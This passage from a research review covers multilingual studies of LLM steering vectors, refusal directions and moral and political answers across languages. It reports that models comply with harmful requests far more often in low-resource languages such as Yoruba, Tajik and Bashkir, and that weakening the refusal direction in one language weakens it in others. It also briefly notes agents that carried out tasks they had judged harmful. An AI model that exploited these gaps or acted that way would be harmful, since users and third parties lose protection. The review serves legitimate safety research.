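If steering a model one way makes its answers more conservative and steering it the opposite way makes them more liberal, general damage to the model can hardly explain both. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B in both directions. They used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts to train a probe on each attention head, one of the small units in a layer that move information between tokens. The best probe was 90% accurate. They then steered the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the total, along the difference of means.

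The model answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis and a social one. Vectors from the English texts shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French as well as in English. But steering also made the model give many refusals and irrelevant replies. This is the average number of unusable answers out of 62 at a medium strength:

| Language | Unsteered | Steered to conservative | Steered to liberal |
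|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

When more than half of the Turkish answers are missing, a new position on the compass may partly reflect which statements the model still answered. Slovenian is the clearest case of transfer, because the model kept answering when steered in either direction. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the side effects reflect how much training data each language has. That can't be the whole explanation, since a push of the same strength towards conservative views left the Turkish answers intact, and French fared much worse than Slovenian despite having far more data. Testing only in English would have missed almost all of these differences.

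### A vector for a task

Vectors can carry more than values from one language to another. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built vectors for labelling the emotions in a sentence. They showed a model five solved examples, recorded the average output of 20 attention heads, and added the result to later runs that had no examples.

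The language a vector came from made little difference. On Chinese sentences, Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 18.4 without a vector, 43.5 with the Chinese vector and 44.2 with the English one. Vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96. In a harder version of the task, the prompt also offered irrelevant labels such as colours. Given the sentence "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No'", the model answered "yellow" without steering and "fear" with it.

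This transfer is cleaner than any in the studies of values, but the vector affected what sort of answer the model gave and did not make it favour fear over joy. If the form of an answer transfers this easily between languages, a supposed value vector could transfer because of the form of the answers it came from, which is a reason for caution about value steering.

### Is it really the value?

A difference of means captures everything that separates the two groups of texts, and value-upholding options tend to differ from their rivals in several ways. In C-Voices, many of the rivals are plainly disreputable. For example, equality is paired with racial superiority, justice with trading money for power, and friendliness with revenge. A vector from such pairs could push the model towards whatever sounds respectable. The value-upholding option is also always option A, and a vector that favoured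 option A, or high ratings in general, would raise the scores in every language. The vector could also capture topic, since options that uphold the rule of law presumably mention laws more often.

Xu and colleagues have some evidence against the format explanation. They also used their vectors to steer answers to 371 open-ended questions from FLAMES, a Chinese safety benchmark, and the answers became more harmless in all four categories tested. But harmlessness is close to respectability, and a model could also score as more harmless by refusing more often.

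The experiments by Han and colleagues are better evidence against the respectability explanation, because power is not an especially respectable value. In text-based games that offer chances to behave unethically, their power vectors increased power-seeking by 7 to 11% and ethical violations by 9 to 12%, while their benevolence vectors reduced both. The games tested Qwen2.5-7B with vectors from English, so the results show that the vectors encode more than respectability, but not that whatever else they encode transfers to other languages.

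Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, looked for such shortcuts systematically, using about 26,000 samples and 20 values from an extended version of Schwartz's theory. Each sample pairs a question with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral. The idea is that vectors for real values should reproduce the circle. With 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, the theory predicts that two values $k$ steps apart have a similarity of

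$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k).$$

Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95 and opposites −1. We would have no reason to expect this pattern from a vector that only worked through some shortcut to the right answer.

The researchers compared seven steering methods. Four start from differences between hidden states, as the difference of means does. The other three adjust a vector until the model gives the desired answers. Both groups were about equally good at steering towards the target value, but in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B they differed sharply in how well their vectors matched the circle:

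| Source of the vectors | Method | Rank correlation with the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between hidden states | SAS (uses a sparse autoencoder) | 0.51 |
| | Difference of means | 0.46 |
| | SphericalSteer | 0.40 |
| | ODESteer | 0.27 |
| Training on the desired answers | BiPO | 0.12 |
| | OPT | 0.11 |
| | COLD-Steer | 0.03 |

The split remained when Abootorabi and colleagues used fresh samples or reworded every question and answer, so particular phrasings can't explain it. It also showed in behaviour. Steering towards one value with the first group of methods tended to raise the values near it on the circle and lower those opposite, while the second group's effects on other values followed no such pattern. Evidently, a vector can steer a model towards its target value while capturing little of that value's meaning.

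The three multilingual studies of values and political views all use the difference of means, which did well in this test. But the test can't rule out the respectability explanation, because Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before comparing them. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part $g$ that all 20 share, such as a push towards respectable answers, and a part specific to its value. If the specific parts form a perfect circle, their average is zero, so the subtraction removes exactly $g$. The vectors would then get a perfect score even if $g$ made up 90% of each one. Topic is also hard to rule out as an explanation, because texts about neighbouring values probably discuss similar things.

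Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, also weakened the match. For the difference of means, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.24. The multilingual results above come mostly or entirely from instruction-tuned models, and Abootorabi and colleagues leave the question open for other languages.

C-Voices would allow a more direct test. A researcher could take the equality vector from the Chinese dilemmas, apply it in Spanish, and measure the effect on all twelve values, with the order of the options shuffled. If support for equality rises clearly more than support for the other values, the vector carries something specific to equality that Chinese and Spanish share. If support for all twelve rises about equally, the vector mostly transfers a push towards the respectable option.

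## Is the refusal of harmful requests one mechanism for all languages?

Researchers have studied refusal more than any other value disposition. Developers deliberately train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal is easier to detect than a preference for fairness. Results on refusal also differ between languages far more than most of the results discussed so far.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used Google Translate to put English requests, some harmful and some harmless, into 13 other languages. They gave three models 572 harmful requests in each language, translated the answers back into English and had a classifier decide whether the model had complied. These are the compliance rates in percent:

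| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
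| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The amount of training data can't be the only cause, since Japanese does much worse than Polish or Dutch. But Yoruba, which has about 47 million speakers, does far worse than the other languages. Newer results suggest that the gap persists. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely deployed models in 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that the models had handled safely in English, the average rate of unsafe answers after translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

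### Nearly parallel directions

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at the end of the prompt. They kept only the harmful requests that the model was likely to refuse, judging by the probability of opening words such as "Sorry".

The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the match was closest around layer 12 of 32. Adding the English direction to Gemma's hidden states lowered compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, and the German and Thai directions worked about as well. Weakening refusal in one language also weakens it in others. For well-covered languages, these results are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the value-steering studies provide, because directions from several source languages all changed the models' behavior.

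In Yoruba, however, adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%. Srivastav saw a refusal persist after a switch from Spanish to English, and infers that safety training in a language like English inherently generalises to any other language in which the model can express a refusal. The Yoruba figures are evidence against this, because all three models sometimes refuse in Yoruba.

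### A weak signal on a shared direction

A model can have a single refusal direction and still refuse in English but comply in Yoruba, because the cosine between two directions ignores their length. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* uses a measure that takes length into account, the percentage of the English direction that harmful requests in language $\ell$ recover:

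$$R_\ell = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{EN}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{EN}} \cdot r_{\text{EN}}},$$

where each $r$ is a difference of means. If $r_\ell$ has a cosine of 0.9 with the English direction but is only a third as long, $R_\ell$ is 30%. The two directions look almost identical, yet a harmful request moves the hidden state less than a third as far towards refusal.

Wang and colleagues explain the failures in a similar way. They measured how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separate with the silhouette score, which compares a hidden state's average distance $a$ from its own group with its average distance $b$ from the other group:

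$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A score near 1 means that the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Llama's average score was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 to 0.24 for German, Chinese and Thai. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the two groups.

But the score doesn't explain the result for Yoruba. Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, although its score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German. Wang and colleagues say that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group but are poorly separated from the harmless ones. Another possibility is an offset, in which the two groups are distinct enough but both lie too far from the point at which the model refuses.

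The two faults can look the same in practice. Suppose that a model refuses when a request scores above 1 along the refusal direction, and that scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. In English, harmful requests average 2 and harmless ones 0. In a second language, an offset lowers every score by 1. In a third, the signal has half its usual strength, so harmful requests average 1 and harmless ones 0. A developer then adds 1 to every score in the second and third languages:

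| Language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful, after the push | Harmless, after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 2% | no push | no push |
| Offset of −1 | 50% | almost 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Half the signal | 50% | 2% | 98% | 50% |

Testing only harmful requests would show the same failure and the same fix in both languages. In the third language, however, the fix makes the model refuse half of all harmless requests.

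### Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the original 14. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia:

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance with harmful requests | After adding the English direction |
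|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | not reported |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% | not reported |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

Here, weaker separation does go with more compliance, even for Yoruba. Only Tajik and Bashkir are out of order, and the confidence intervals for their silhouette scores touch.

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The Belarusian direction is close to the English one, perhaps because Belarusian resembles Russian. Cantonese seems to have benefited from Mandarin in a similar way in EuroLLM. The Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, but matches it better at layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction matches better at about layers 20 to 25. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect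 on refusal in any language, including their own. This could partly be an artefact of the method, which keeps only harmful requests that the model leans towards refusing. In Tajik there may be too few of these for a good estimate.

The English direction had a larger effect in Tajik and Bashkir than one might infer from the remaining compliance of 43% and 41%. It reduced compliance by almost 50 percentage points in both, twice the fall in Belarusian, where compliance started much lower. If compliance is $\sigma(x)$, as in a probe, the direction lowered $x$ by about 3.5 in Belarusian, 2.7 in Tajik and 2.4 in Bashkir. A reduction of 3.5, as in Belarusian, would still have left compliance at about 26% in Tajik and 18% in Bashkir. So the effect on $x$ was somewhat weaker in these two languages, but they also started much further from refusal.

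These results come from one model and three added languages. Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least sure of the Bashkir ones. The steering test also covered only harmful requests, so it didn't measure how many harmless ones the steered model would have refused.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) provides some evidence from other models. It used only English hidden states to restore refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The paper interprets the original failures to refuse as a sign that a refusal mechanism is present but doesn't activate. Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by less than 0.35 points, but this kind of exam is a poor test for needless refusals.

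### Recognised but not refused

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked at both kinds of request in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended the translated dataset to 23 languages and tested the same three models as Wang and colleagues. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

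The researchers then computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored requests in the other languages along it. In most of them, a harmful request outscored a harmless one more than 85% of the time, including several where the model rarely refused. But in low-resource languages, harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource ones, and the models needed a stronger push to reach their highest refusal rates. A cut-off set on high-resource languages often worked poorly in a new language, though one or two harmful and harmless examples from that language were often enough to improve it.

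This is what an offset would look like, and it supports the title's claim that the models represent the harm but fail to act on it. But the evidence that they recognize harm is weaker than it seems. The harmful requests come from benchmarks of dangerous and illegal acts and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so a direction could separate them by topic or phrasing rather than by harm. Aziz and colleagues also tried other harmful requests, including some that Indonesian speakers wrote or edited, but took the harmless ones from the same everyday collection. A harder test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous.

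The averages also hide that in some languages, refusal has little to do with harm. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% and 5.4%. The language model that judged these answers overcounts refusals somewhat, which may be why the Yoruba figure is higher than the one Wang and colleagues' table implies. But overcounting can't explain why Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests at such similar rates.

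Needless refusals are also the main drawback of crude repairs. Across the six low-resource languages, an existing steering method called AdaSteer raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 43.9% to 59.6%, but it also raised the rate for harmless ones from 9.9% to 52.8%. Aziz and colleagues' method uses a classifier to decide which requests to push towards refusal. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, it produced refusal rates of 67.2% for harmful requests and 12.7% for harmless ones.

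In Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests, and the researchers pushed Qwen's hidden states to make it refuse them. Qwen still answered most of these, which amounted to more than half of all the harmful requests. For Gemma, by contrast, almost all the remaining failures came from the classifier's mistakes. Qwen in Amharic therefore seems to lack part of the link between recognising harm and refusing, not just the right threshold.

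### When English is the least safe language

Some models are less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from commercial models in ten languages for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 61 configurations, many of which were the same model with different sampling settings. In 22 of them, including all 16 configurations of Grok and all 4 of DeepSeek, the model gave more unsafe answers in English. Grok's rate of unsafe answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the request explains little of this difference, since it appeared in only 2.2% of Grok's responses.

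To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a model from educational testing, in which the language models are the students and the harmful requests are the exam questions:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the general safety of model $j$, $\delta_{jL}$ is its adjustment for language $L$, and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of request $i$ in English. The term $\gamma_L$ is an offset for the whole language, $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of request $i$ in that language, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the request distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. If languages differed only by an offset, every $\tau_{iL}$ would be zero. Some were large, especially for requests about theft and weapons. Severe mistranslations caused some of the large values, but overall translation quality explained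 only about 1% of the variation.

Models that refused one kind of harm also tended to refuse the others, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. But careful developers could produce the same pattern without a shared mechanism, by training their models well on every kind of harm. The pattern was also much weaker on a second benchmark. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from examining hidden states and running interventions, which outsiders can't do with commercial models.

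### A value or a trained habit?

The two main studies of hidden states build almost the same vector, which Wang and colleagues call a refusal direction and Aziz and colleagues call a harmfulness direction. The first name suggests a habit of answering in a certain way, while the second suggests a concern about harm. Both teams chose the layer by its effect on refusal, so the method doesn't show which name is better. Wang and colleagues cite other research that found that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently, first identifying harm and then triggering a refusal.

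In well-covered languages, models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones well, so their refusals are more than a bare habit of saying "Sorry". They could still be a selective habit, just as a spam filter distinguishes spam from other messages without objecting to fraud. The same limit applies to the argument in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which strengthened pathways that several languages share for safety, found no excessive refusal of harmless requests, and concluded that these pathways are more than a refusal style.

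A value would show up in a wider range of situations than a habit. A model that cared about harm should also advise a character in a story against it and stop when it notices harm in the middle of a task. The computer-use agents in *SEAM* often carried out tasks that they had judged harmful. Qwen's Amharic failures show a similar gap in chat between recognizing harm and acting on that recognition. Both suggest that refusal is a fairly narrow disposition that training linked to recognizing harm, more strongly in some settings and languages than in others.

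If so, nearly parallel refusal directions are good evidence that languages can share a disposition, but weak evidence that they share a wider concern about harm. Researchers could test for the wider concern by adding the English refusal direction while a model answers Chinese-language moral dilemmas in which both options are legal and neither calls for a refusal. The model should choose the less harmful option more often if the direction carries a concern about harm, and mostly decline to choose if it carries only a habit of refusing.

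## Do models give the same moral and political answers in every language?

Developers want models to refuse the same harmful requests in every language, which gives refusals a clear standard. Most moral and political questions lack such a standard. For example, probably few developers have trained a model to hold a particular view on whether work should come before leisure. A model's answers to such questions show what users of each language are told.

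### Polyglots and multitudes

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, test whether a multilingual model is a polyglot, which gives the same answer whatever language the question is in, or a multitude, which answers like a collection of monolingual models, each with its own values.

Labat and colleagues took their questions from the European Values Study, an international survey that human translators have put into many languages. They matched 142 questions across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and released them as the Multilingual European Value Survey. The experiment uses the 24 questions with a five-point scale, usually from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

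Models often change their answers for trivial reasons, so the researchers varied three things that shouldn't matter: the order of the five options (all 120 orders), their labels (letters or numbers), and the end of the prompt (nothing, a space or a new line). With eight languages, this makes 120 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 5,760 prompts per question. Instead of having the model write a sentence, they took the label it gave the highest probability as its answer.

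Labat and colleagues put the first ten questions to more than thirty models and measured how often each model gave its most common answer. A model that guessed would do so 20% of the time. Only seven models exceeded 40%, all instruction-tuned and with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Even the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B reached only 25%. The seven models then answered the other 14 questions, and Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent over all 24, at 59%.

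To see how much of the remaining variation comes from language, the researchers merged the answers into agree, neutral and disagree and computed the mutual information between the response $R$ and the language $L$:

$$I(R;L) = H(R) - H(R \mid L).$$

Here $H(R)$ is the entropy of the answers over all prompts, and $H(R \mid L)$ is the average entropy that remains once the language is known. A model that always agreed in four languages and always disagreed in the other four would score 1 bit. The seven models' averages ranged from 0.19 bits (Llama 3.1 70B) to 0.35 bits (Qwen2.5-7B). Llama's answers had a total entropy of 0.84 bits, so language accounts for just over a fifth of their inconsistency.

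The order of the options accounts for about as much as the language does, 0.21 to 0.26 bits. Order has 120 possible values, so it can look informative by chance. After Labat and colleagues adjust for this, language accounts for more than order in all seven models. But their adjustment penalises any variable with many values, whether or not chance inflated its score, so it seems safer to say that the two matter about equally. This result fits neither hypothesis well, because a polyglot's answers wouldn't depend on the language and a multitude's would at least be consistent within each language.

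### Which questions split by language

The averages conceal large differences between questions. For each model and language, the researchers found the most common answer, which gives 56 answers per question:

| Statement | Information from language (bits) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 0.56 | 31 | 16 | 9 |
| Adult children have the main duty to care for a seriously ill parent | 0.43 | 34 | 12 | 10 |
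| Work should always come first | 0.39 | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 8 | 18 | 30 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as others | 0.15 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.14 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Men have more right to scarce jobs than women | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

Models answer questions about work and family duties differently depending on the language, but their answers about gender, same-sex parents and pollution hardly vary. Labat and colleagues suggest that preference training may explain this difference, because its guidelines for harmless answers cover discrimination and often environmental damage but not work ethic. They also suggest that the models' languages may not be fully aligned with one another.

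An offset could produce the same pattern. As the earlier example showed, an offset changes the verdict only on acts that score near the threshold. If a model scores sexist hiring far below its threshold for agreement, no moderate offset will make it agree in any language. A statement about leisure may score close enough to the threshold for a small offset to change the answer. Under this account, preference training could push some questions far from the threshold. The same model would then look like a polyglot on some questions and a multitude on others, even though it has only one set of values.

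How much the models' answers to a question vary doesn't by itself determine how much they depend on language. Answers varied almost equally on whether people exaggerate environmental threats (1.34 bits) and whether having children is a duty (1.36 bits), but language accounted for 0.20 bits of the variation on the first question and 0.38 bits on the second.

Counting only the most common answer in each language can also exaggerate the differences between languages. On whether employers should prefer their own nationals to immigrants, Mistral Nemo mostly agreed in four languages and mostly disagreed in the other four. But language accounted for only 0.16 bits, so the majorities must have been slim. The choice of model mattered more on this question. Llama 3.1 70B agreed in seven of the eight languages, and Qwen2.5-72B disagreed in seven.

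### How far to trust a survey answer

Reading the probability of a single label is only one way to survey a model. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. He asked for either a number alone or a step-by-step justification followed by a number. He also compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, with sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

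These choices could reverse the conclusion. When a Mistral model justified its answers and used sampling, its answers were about as close to the average American answers as another Western country's, with a mean squared difference of 0.022, compared with 0.009 between Americans and Britons. With greedy decoding, the difference was 0.188, which is more than the largest difference between any two countries, 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

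Matching a population's average answers is also not enough to share its outlook, because people's opinions are correlated. For instance, those who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický treated each conversation with a model as one respondent, computed the correlation between every pair of answers, and compared the resulting tables. The distance between two human populations was 0.64 to 0.95, while the distance between a model and a population was 1.1 to 2.1. The Mistral setup that came closest to the American averages had a distance of 1.62, because its answers were too strongly correlated.

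Libovický recommends at least 100 samples per question, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten. A gap of a few points between a model's French and German answers, measured with one prompt and one sample, is therefore weak evidence of different values. Even a reliable gap shows only that the model's survey answers differ. Libovický knows of no established way to check whether those answers match the values in the model's other writing.

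### Political questions

Voting on a concrete proposal is a little closer to making a decision than agreeing with a statement is. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave leading models from early 2026 the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and asked them to vote yes or no. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 47 of the 48 proposals (98%), while Mistral Large did so on only 50%.

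Mistral's inconsistency seems to arise partly because it accepts proposals more often in some languages than in others, regardless of the proposals' politics. In German it rejected 83% of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike, so at least two-thirds of its inconsistent votes must be on proposals that it rejected in German but not in some other language.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that changing the language affects some models' political scores differently from others', which can change how the models rank. They gave the Political Compass Test to five models, including GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. Between four and five of the ten pairwise rankings reversed when the test was in Spanish or French instead of English, though some of these were between models with very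 similar scores. The general pattern held in a fresh translation of the test, but the size of some shifts, and occasionally their direction, depended on the wording or on which political test they used.

Not every study finds large differences between languages. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, for example, found very few before it trained its models. *Navigating the Digital Spectrum* (2026) reaches an intermediate conclusion, that models apply a broadly shared political map with small shifts for each language. Changing the language often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the political compass, but a model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian stayed nearer to that corner than to the opposite one in all 14 languages. This fits the offset account, although opposite corners are so far apart that only a very large shift could have moved the model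 nearer to the opposite one.

### Separating the question from the reasoning

All these studies change the language of the whole exchange, so they can't show whether a model reads a question differently or reasons about it differently. Li and colleagues separated the two in the experiment that produced the opposite verdicts on the paternity test. They varied the input language and the reasoning language independently, so a model also judged English stories while reasoning in Chinese, and vice versa.

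The researchers used two sets of dilemmas: 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 scenarios adapted from a Chinese benchmark into the same form. Language models translated each set into the other language. The system prompt set the reasoning language, for example by telling the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". The model then judged whether the author had acted wrongly.

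Let $Y(s, r)$ be the percentage of authors a model condemns when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $r$. The effect of each language is the average change when only that language changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{input}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(\text{ZH},\text{EN}) - Y(\text{EN},\text{EN})| + |Y(\text{ZH},\text{ZH}) - Y(\text{EN},\text{ZH})|\big),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(\text{EN},\text{ZH}) - Y(\text{EN},\text{EN})| + |Y(\text{ZH},\text{ZH}) - Y(\text{ZH},\text{EN})|\big).$$

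Two models show how much the results vary. These are the percentages of authors they condemned in the Reddit dilemmas:

| Story | Reasoning | Ernie 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 54.9 | 42.7 |
| English | Chinese | 33.7 | 40.0 |
| Chinese | English | 57.4 | 43.4 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 30.9 | 44.8 |

For Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the input effect averages about 2.7 percentage points (from 2.5 and 2.8) and the reasoning effect about 23.9 (from 21.2 and 26.5). For Claude, both effects are below 3 points.

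Across nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and an input effect of 3.5 on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese dilemmas. Repeating the Reddit experiment with Google Translate gave a similar ratio. However, applying the formulas to the rates they publish for individual models gives different averages, 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both calculations, but the claim that it matters twice as much is only approximate.

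The result also holds only for the overall rate of condemnation. The input language and the reasoning language matter about equally for individual verdicts. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing only the input language reversed an average of 18.3% of verdicts, and changing only the reasoning language reversed 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the input language reversed slightly more. But reasoning in Chinese tended to make models more lenient, while reading the story in Chinese made some verdicts harsher and others milder, so those changes largely cancelled out in the overall rate.

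### Severity and priorities

To find out what changes when a verdict does, Li and colleagues scored each story from −2 to +2 on seven moral considerations, such as care, loyalty and purity, according to how far each one guided the author. They treated authority in the family and authority in society as separate considerations. They then fitted a logistic regression for each model and language condition:

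$$\log\frac{P(\text{condemn})}{1 - P(\text{condemn})} = \beta_0 + \sum_{d} \beta_d\, m_d.$$

Here $m_d$ is the story's score on consideration $d$, and the coefficient $\beta_d$ is the weight the model gives it. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the model's baseline severity. If a model changes its priorities in Chinese, the order of the coefficients should change. If it only becomes more lenient, the intercept should fall.

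When Ernie reasoned about English stories in Chinese instead of English, its intercept fell from 0.22 to −0.73, which lowers the probability that it condemns an author whose story scores zero on everything from 55% to 33%. Its coefficient for care barely changed, from −0.76 to −0.75, so concern for others counted in an author's favor about equally in both languages.

Across all the models, the ranking of the considerations was similar from one language to another. The rank correlation between languages averaged 0.88 and was never below 0.82. For comparison, swapping three pairs of neighbours in a list of seven gives a correlation of 0.89. The similar rankings are the evidence for what Li and colleagues call calibration drift, a change in severity rather than in priorities.

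The coefficients correspond to the shared direction in the earlier example, and the intercept corresponds to the offset. If the analogy holds, a developer could correct much of the disagreement by adjusting one threshold per language, without retraining the model's values. But neither stable coefficients nor matching answers prove that the languages share a direction inside the model.

A constant offset, which can change verdicts in only one direction, also explains some models better than others. Changing Claude's reasoning language reversed 13.3% of its verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas but moved its rate of condemnation by only about 2 points, so most of the reversals must have cancelled each other out. These reversals look like reactions to individual stories, and recalibrating a threshold would do little to correct them.

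A rank correlation can also miss a shift in priorities that all models share, because a consideration can count for more or less without changing rank. In all nine models, the coefficient for purity became more negative when the story and the reasoning both changed from English to Chinese, so authors guided by purity got milder verdicts. In Claude it went from −0.10 to −0.24. The shift depends more on the language of the story than on that of the reasoning. It may come from noisy scores, since the models that scored the stories agreed least on purity.

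Models' written explanations seem to vary more between languages than their priorities do. *One Model, Many Morals* scored every sentence of models' reasoning with a dictionary of moral words in the relevant language, and reports that the weight of different moral values shifted between languages, especially towards the end of the reasoning. These dictionaries may not be equally sensitive in every language, and the considerations a model writes about may not be the ones that decide its verdict. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that models' priorities are stable across languages.

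Li and colleagues' case studies support the same conclusion. In one, a couple who have lost their home are staying with relatives and take a shower together, and the hosts ask them to stop. With English throughout, the model condemned the hosts for imposing a needless restriction on guests under stress, but with Chinese throughout, it defended the hosts' right to set rules and mentioned Chinese family culture. The researchers picked cases with large shifts, so these aren't typical, but the differences are hard to explain as the same priorities applied more gently.

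### What the instruction controls

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment covers only English and Chinese, and that its stories are mostly about conflicts between people, not about policy or matters of life and death. With only two languages tested, the experiment can't show whether the leniency is specific to Chinese or would appear in any language other than English.

The Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as the English. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have reasoned less in Chinese, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. Comparing equally thorough reasoning in both languages would separate these explanations.

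The instruction also controls only the language of the reasoning that a model writes, and models sometimes ignore it. When Ernie was given the Chinese set's stories in Chinese and told to reason in English, it always reasoned in Chinese. Yet it condemned the author in 43.6% of the stories under that instruction, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. The language of the written reasoning can't explain this difference, since it was Chinese both times. Perhaps Ernie answered as the native English speaker that the prompt described. Among the six models that followed the instruction at least 90% of the time, the reasoning effect was still larger than the input effect, but only about 1.5 times as large.

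In a small follow-up with 30 stories, Li and colleagues asked three models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by 12% to 33%, so role-playing probably explains some but not all of the effect.

They also checked whether verdicts change when the reasoning stays the same. Across all pairs of runs that differed only in reasoning language, the verdict changed in 19.3%. Among the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, it changed in 14.5%. The figure fell to 2.9% when the final explanations were also very similar, but this is less informative because an explanation justifies its verdict, so very similar explanations would rarely accompany different verdicts. The 14.5% figure suggests that much of the change happens without an obvious difference in the reasoning, perhaps when the model turns its reasoning into a verdict.

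### The foreign-language effect in people

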